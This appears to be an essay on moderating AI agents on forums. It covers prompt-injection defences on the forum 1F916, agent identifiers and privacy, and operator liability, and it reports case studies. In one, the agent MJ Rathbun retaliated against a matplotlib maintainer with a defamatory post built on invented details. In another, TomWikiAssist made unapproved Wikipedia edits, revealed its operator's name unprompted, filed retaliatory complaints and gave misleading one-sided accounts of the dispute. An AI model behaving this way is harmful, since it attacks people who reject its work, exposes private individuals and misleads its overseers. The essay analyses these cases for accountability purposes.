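1F916 relies mainly on limiting volume. Each member may make one post, 20 comments and 50 votes a day, and the server rejects near-duplicates. The rules don't restrict opinions. A single member can do little damage under these limits, but an operator with 88 keys could make 88 posts and cast 4,400 votes a day. Members can't vote for themselves, though two accounts with the same operator could vote for each other. The published rules include no fee or limit on registering, so the forum seems to have little defence against someone who registers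 many accounts and varies the wording of each post.

An AI agent running on Claude maintains the code for the forum 1F916 and reviews proposed changes. A human, whom the rules call the landlord, controls the domain, hosting account and credentials, and can veto the agent's decisions. Members don't need anyone to answer for them, but the landlord can answer for the forum as a whole.

1F916 also addresses prompt injection, which can let an attacker control an account without having its key. The forum offers a read-only connection on which the server refuses any attempt to post, vote or register, whatever the agent has read. An operator could use this connection for browsing and connect the agent to the full service only when the agent has something to post. The forum warns that this protects only its own records, so a malicious post could still cause the agent to misuse its operator's files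 or other accounts.

### Agent identifiers and privacy

An agent identifier is a label that lets a site recognise an agent, and perhaps whoever is responsible for it, each time it appears. Meta's registry would link the label to a human owner, but other designs identify only the agent. MoltCities, a site where agents set up personal web pages, uses one of these designs, and ClawHub hosts instructions for the site.

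An agent joins MoltCities using a matching pair of keys, one public and one private. It sends the site the public key, receives a piece of text called a challenge, and signs it with the private key. The site can then check the signature with the public key. The private key never has to leave the agent's computer.

If a forum required such a signature with every post, an intruder who only copied its database couldn't pose as the agents, because public keys can't produce signatures. An intruder who could edit the database, as Wiz could on Moltbook, might replace an agent's public key with their own, so the forum would still have to protect its records. Signatures also don't reveal how many agents one operator runs, because a program can generate thousands of key pairs, each of which would look like a separate member.

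Linking identifiers to people would help with that problem, but there are good privacy objections. Moltbook's exposed owner records listed private email addresses alongside X names. A registry covering many sites would be a more attractive target, and a leak could link a person to everything their agents had posted across those sites. A public registry would also make an agent's accidental disclosures about its operator more harmful, because readers could look up who the operator was.

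The company running the registry could also follow agents from site to site, and a mistaken ban could shut an operator out everywhere. Using a separate identifier for each forum would reduce both risks. Within a forum, all of an operator's agents could share one identifier, which would let moderators limit or ban them together without learning the operator's name.

Under Friedman and Resnick's proposal for one pseudonym per person, the intermediary never learns who holds which pseudonym, so it couldn't reveal an operator's name even if a court asked. That is acceptable for spam, where the forum mainly needs to stop the same operator from coming back. But victims of fraud may need a name to recover their money, which requires someone to keep a record connecting pseudonyms to people. That record could leak, as Moltbook's did.

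## Case reports: sanctions on agents and on their operators

A forum that can't find an agent's operator can still act against the agent's account. Three cases from early 2026 show what may happen next. All three took place in communities run by and for people, where the agents' first offence was taking part without permission. That wouldn't be an offence on an agent forum, but moderators there also have to choose between penalising the account and the person behind it.

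### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers were struggling with a surge of poor contributions written by AI, so they required every submission to involve a person who understood the code. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it.

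In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the agent responded by looking up his past contributions and personal information, then publishing a long blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI. The agent claimed that he felt threatened and was protecting his "little fiefdom", and it presented invented details as facts. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including to "fight back".

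The agent later apologised on its blog and in the discussion where Shambaugh had rejected its code, but it left the attack online and continued to submit code to other projects.

In a follow-up post, Shambaugh explained that he had reserved the task for inexperienced programmers. He had spent longer describing and testing the change than it would have taken him to make it, because he wanted to teach a newcomer who might stay. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

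About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. Readers who saw his account or the full discussion were less likely to support it.

At this stage, the rejection was the only sanction. It kept the code out of matplotlib but provoked the attack, and Shambaugh had no authority over the agent's blog or its work elsewhere. Moderators who sign their decisions risk similar attacks. An agent forum could issue decisions from a shared staff account to make it harder for an agent to single out one volunteer.

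### The search for MJ Rathbun's operator

Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. He wanted to know which model the agent used and what its persona file contained. To guard against impostors, he asked the operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the sender controlled the agent without revealing their name, although someone who had stolen the agent's credentials could pass the same check.

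Meanwhile, a reader showed Shambaugh how to collect the agent's activity from GitHub, the site where matplotlib and many other projects keep their code. He found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch.

He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is strong evidence that a program was running, because few people could keep up such a schedule. But the record would look almost the same if an operator had sent the agent one instruction to write the attack.

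The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces a fourth post by Shambaugh, which discusses the operator's statement. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did.

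The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, manage its own schedule and blog frequently about its work. When it told them about a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the negative reaction, they told it only to "act more professional".

The agent's persona file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech, not back down when it was right, and not be an asshole. Shambaugh was most struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the tricks people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

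The agent may have written some of the file itself, because OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation for agents to update it. The operator didn't know when the instruction about not backing down was added or changed. They also said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, so it could have picked up some of its attitudes there.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had attacked him without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. The operator's statement had spelling mistakes and was less focused than the agent's posts, which suggests that they had different writers. But outsiders can't verify the statement, and Shambaugh acknowledges that the operator could have invented the persona file too.

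The operator never explained why they left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and its GitHub account became inactive. The operator probably switched the agent off, since it had just published a post titled "My Internals -- Before The Lights Go Out". Shambaugh also asked GitHub to keep the account so that people could study what had happened. Freezing an offending account prevents new posts and preserves this evidence, which a forum would lose by deleting the account.

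Nobody seems to have punished the operator. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location and background but didn't publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt. The agent apparently stopped because the operator agreed to a request.

### TomWikiAssist's block and complaint

TomWikiAssist wrote Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. On 6 March 2026, volunteers who check new articles recognised its writing as AI-generated. According to The Wikipedian, TomWikiAssist soon confirmed that it was an OpenClaw agent running on Claude. It also added a notice to its user page saying that it took responsibility for checking the accuracy and sources of its edits.

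An editor blocked the account. In a blog post of 12 March, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), the agent later agreed that the block was justified: "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair". But it also complained in the post that editors had flagged it after weeks of accurate work. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) dates the agent's first edits to the first week of March, only days before editors flagged it. A moderator hearing an appeal should therefore check an agent's version of events against the server's records.

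The dispute grew after the block. Wikipedia normally lets blocked users write on their own discussion pages so they can appeal. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked TomWikiAssist asked it there what it had been trying to do. It replied at length and, without being asked, gave the full name of its alleged operator.

Editors also tried to halt the agent by posting text meant to trigger its model's safety features, though reports differ on whether this worked. The agent then drafted a formal complaint against one of them. It accused the editor of incivility for using "clanker", an insult for robots, and of harassment for interfering with its ability to reply. It called requests for its operator's identity an attack on a private individual. The block prevented it from filing the complaint on the administrators' page, so it asked an uninvolved editor to consider filing one. Wikipedia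 then stopped it from writing even on its own discussion page.

The agent took its complaints elsewhere. On its blog, it portrayed the editors as hostile and left out its own complaint against one of them. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes another remark from the blog: "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply." The agent also posted about the dispute on Moltbook, where another agent offered sympathetic advice.

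The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial modelling company. He had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). Gizmodo, citing his interview with 404 Media, reports that he thought Wikipedia lacked important material and the agent could do a decent job of adding it.

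Jacobs called the ban an overreaction and objected to editors' efforts to find out who ran the agent. He told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia, so some of the apparent retaliation may have been his idea. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* describes a later interview in which he said the community was burying its head in the sand.

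The block stopped the account's edits, but it doesn't seem to have persuaded Jacobs that he had done anything wrong. Wikipedia's bot policy allows sanctions on people who run unapproved bots, though press reports don't mention any against Jacobs.

### HermeneuticMind hid and went silent

That March, Wikipedia editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which used home internet addresses and ignored warnings. It edited a range of articles, and its edits appeared to come from a language model.

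HermeneuticMind stopped when editors acted, and an administrator blocked the account. The agent didn't argue, complain about an editor or reveal an operator's name. The Wikipedian considers neither agent particularly sophisticated or hard to catch, though the comparison wouldn't include agents that avoided detection.

Editors spent much less time arguing with HermeneuticMind, but they learned less about who was responsible. Its operator could have returned under a new name and from different addresses, so the end of one account's activity isn't good evidence that the operator stopped.

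TomWikiAssist's operator received publicity and criticism because the agent was honest about being an agent, while HermeneuticMind's operator kept their privacy. Moderators who want agents to identify themselves need to give honest operators some advantage, such as a shorter suspension or a simple way to return with permission. An agent forum could do this, but Wikipedia could offer little to the operators of agents that write articles, because it soon banned nearly all AI-written article text.

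### Moltbook's old and new terms

Moltbook's original rules made agents responsible for what they posted and operators responsible for monitoring their agents. The terms that replaced those rules in March 2026 hold users solely responsible for their agents' actions, whether or not the users intended them.

The original arrangement put most of the blame on the party with the least to lose. TomWikiAssist made a similar promise on its user page, but it had no money or separate reputation to back it. If its articles had contained serious errors, editors could have taken away its account, but someone else would still have had to repair the damage.

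The duty to monitor was more useful because a forum could have penalised MJ Rathbun's operator for neglect without deciding whether the operator wanted the attack to happen. The operator would probably have broken this duty by telling the agent not to ask about comments, publishing its posts without review and leaving it running after the attack.

The new terms make intention irrelevant. If the attack had taken place on Moltbook under those terms, the operator would have been responsible under all three of Shambaugh's explanations. Moltbook wouldn't have needed private messages, activity logs or a reliable copy of the persona file to decide who was responsible.

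But terms of service don't help identify a person who gave false details or none. They also set out responsibilities between Moltbook and its users, so they don't settle whether someone outside the forum could recover damages. To do that, Shambaugh would have needed a legal claim of his own and a defendant he could find.

No public report seems to describe Moltbook punishing an operator under the new terms. The suspensions that interrupted Zenity Labs' experiment applied to individual accounts, and the researchers continued with other accounts. Moltbook may have warned or barred operators privately, but without figures it is impossible to tell whether the new wording has changed anyone's behavior.

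### What operators can pay for and change

The best argument for holding operators responsible is that they can do more about a problem than the agents can. They may have money to compensate a victim, and they can change an agent's instructions, limit its access or switch it off. They can also take precautions.

MJ Rathbun disagreed in a GitHub comment. It argued that a human employee can be retrained or dismissed, but asked what an operator could do "beyond adding a system prompt note". The comment seems confused, since MJ Rathbun also claimed that the agent had deployed itself. It also underestimated the operator's control. The operator could have rewritten the persona file, required approval before each blog post, removed the agent's access to its blog, or shut the agent down on the first day.

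Jacobs could have asked Wikipedia's editors before starting the agent, or had it suggest sources for people to use instead of editing. An editor who searched public code records found evidence that Jacobs had changed the agent's code during the dispute. If so, he could also have stopped its complaint.

Neither case shows an operator paying for the harm. The operator of the agent that disrupted DN42 did receive a cloud bill of more than $6,500, but the bill wasn't a penalty for the disruption. Amazon could charge the operator because the operator had a customer account. A forum that wanted to collect compensation would need a similar arrangement, such as a deposit paid before the agent joined.

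Shambaugh's strongest example of accountability is how the news site Ars Technica responded after its article about the attack attributed AI-generated quotations to him. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and its reporter apologised. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and they knew whom to blame because the article had a known author. The site also had a reputation to protect. By contrast, MJ Rathbun's post stayed online even after the agent apologised.

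Shambaugh concludes from the contrast that AI agents should have to identify themselves, that operators should be liable, that others should be able to trace who owns an agent, and that platforms should have to enforce these rules. His case shows why a victim would want such rules, but they might not have prevented the attack, because an operator who believed their agent was harmless might not have supervised it more closely.

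### When the operator didn't foresee the harm

Operators can object that they didn't choose what their agents did. MJ Rathbun's operator had asked for bug fixes, not an attack on a maintainer, and the persona file didn't mention revenge. If Shambaugh's 75% estimate is right, holding the operator responsible would probably punish them for something they never asked for.

The operator had reason to expect some kind of trouble, though the exact attack was hard to predict. They had given an agent strong opinions, a public blog and contact with strangers, then discouraged it from asking for guidance. Jacobs had even more reason to expect a dispute, because he sent an agent to edit a site that already required approval for bots.

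Under a rule based on carelessness, a forum would judge operators by the precautions they took, treating someone who reviewed every post more leniently than someone who ignored the agent for a week. That seems fair, but it would be hard to apply. Outsiders know about the lax supervision of MJ Rathbun only because its operator described it, and a less candid person could have claimed to check every post.

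Moltbook's rule avoids that problem by ignoring intention. It also gives people a reason to run fewer agents if they can't supervise them all. But a careful operator may be held responsible for a rare mistake they couldn't reasonably have prevented. The unfairness is small if the first consequence is a pause while they correct the agent, but serious if it is a permanent ban on everything they run.

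A stronger objection is that, under a strict reading of the new terms, an operator might have to answer for posts made with a stolen API key, even when Moltbook itself had exposed the key. None of these three agents appears to have been hijacked, so the cases don't test this objection, but Moltbook's own breach shows why the terms need an exception for stolen keys.

A forum could still pause a stolen account immediately. Moderators would need to record the pause as a precaution rather than a finding of misconduct, particularly if other forums used the record.

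### Operators nobody can find

Anonymity was a more common obstacle than theft. The public learned the operator's name in only one of the three cases, where TomWikiAssist disclosed it before any official process identified him. MJ Rathbun's operator chose to contact Shambaugh but did not give a name. HermeneuticMind's operator remains unknown.

Three cases are too few to estimate how often forums could find an operator. Press coverage also probably favours cases in which someone talks over those in which an agent quietly loses its account, so the share of operators who can be identified may be even lower than these cases suggest.

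An agent's own statement isn't enough to identify its operator. TomWikiAssist could have given the wrong name by mistake or invented one, so banning Jacobs on its word alone would have been risky. Its disclosure does seem to have been accurate, since Jacobs later spoke to reporters about running it. Wikipedia's rules strictly protect editors from having others reveal their identities, but they don't settle who is responsible when an agent reveals an editor's identity.

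Asking for a matching key, as Shambaugh did, would reduce that risk. A forum could send a code to the operator's registered address and require the operator to post it through the agent. This confirms that the person at that address controls the account now, but not that they controlled it at the time of the offence, so moderators would also need login records.

Liability may encourage operators to hide. MJ Rathbun's operator had already separated the agent's accounts from their own and divided its work among model companies. The operator said the separate accounts protected their personal data, which is sensible when software might leak it. But the same arrangement makes an operator harder to hold responsible, so greater penalties would give others more reason to copy it.

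Operator liability can still deter businesses that want customers to recognise their agents, because they can't easily hide. It may also deter operators who want to protect established accounts. But a threatened fine does little to deter an operator like HermeneuticMind's unless the forum can connect the agent to a person.

### Acting against the agent without finding its operator

Moderators can block an account without waiting for an investigation. Editors flagged and blocked TomWikiAssist within days of its first reported edits, before it named Jacobs. Wikipedia blocked HermeneuticMind without learning who ran it. In both cases, editors only had to establish that the account was breaking the site's rules.

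MJ Rathbun's operator took much longer to act, leaving the agent running for six days after the attack. An agent on Moltbook's 30-minute schedule would make 288 visits in that time. The DN42 agent's operator shut it down after 24 hours, which would still allow 48 visits on the same schedule. A forum that waits for operators to act could receive hundreds more posts from a faulty agent.

GitHub could have stopped more of MJ Rathbun's activity than the matplotlib maintainers could. The agent posted its blog through GitHub and sent code to projects there, so a site-wide suspension would have interrupted both. It wouldn't have removed copies of the attack or prevented the agent from using other services. Submolt moderators are in a similar position to the maintainers, because they can exclude an agent from their own community but not from the rest of Moltbook.

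Sanctions on the account also depend less on whether the agent is autonomous. A Wikipedia editor pointed out that the site would treat a real agent and a person pretending to be one the same way. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to stop the conduct, but moderators still can't use it to determine whether changing the agent's instructions will fix the problem, because a person posing as an agent might start again.

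The main weakness of these sanctions is that an agent can continue the dispute on other sites, which the site that imposed the sanction usually can't control. MJ Rathbun responded to a rejected contribution with a blog post, and TomWikiAssist complained on a blog and Moltbook after losing access to Wikipedia. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to blog about its work, and TomWikiAssist's operator, Jacobs, may have suggested that it write about the block.

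A sanction could also teach an agent the wrong lesson. In its second post, MJ Rathbun listed fighting back as a lesson from the rejection. Its persona file included instructions to use its files as memory and update them. There is no evidence that it copied the lesson into those files, but an agent that did could become more aggressive after each warning. A factual notice that names the broken rule and gives the operator a way to respond would be less likely to have this effect than a long argument with the agent.

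An agent's apology is weak evidence that the underlying problem has been fixed. After MJ Rathbun apologised, Shambaugh reported no further personal attacks, but the agent kept making unsolicited submissions and later argued about how much blame its operator deserved. Before lifting a suspension, moderators would learn more by asking the operator what they had changed and then watching the agent during a trial period.

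A forum can sanction both an agent and its operator with an indefinite block that lasts until the operator responds, like those Wikipedia uses for bots. If GitHub had blocked MJ Rathbun this way, its operator would have had to respond before the agent could submit more code. To lift such a block on TomWikiAssist, Jacobs would have had to seek approval for the bot, and Wikipedia would probably have refused. HermeneuticMind's account would have stayed blocked, but its operator could have opened another without answering for the first.
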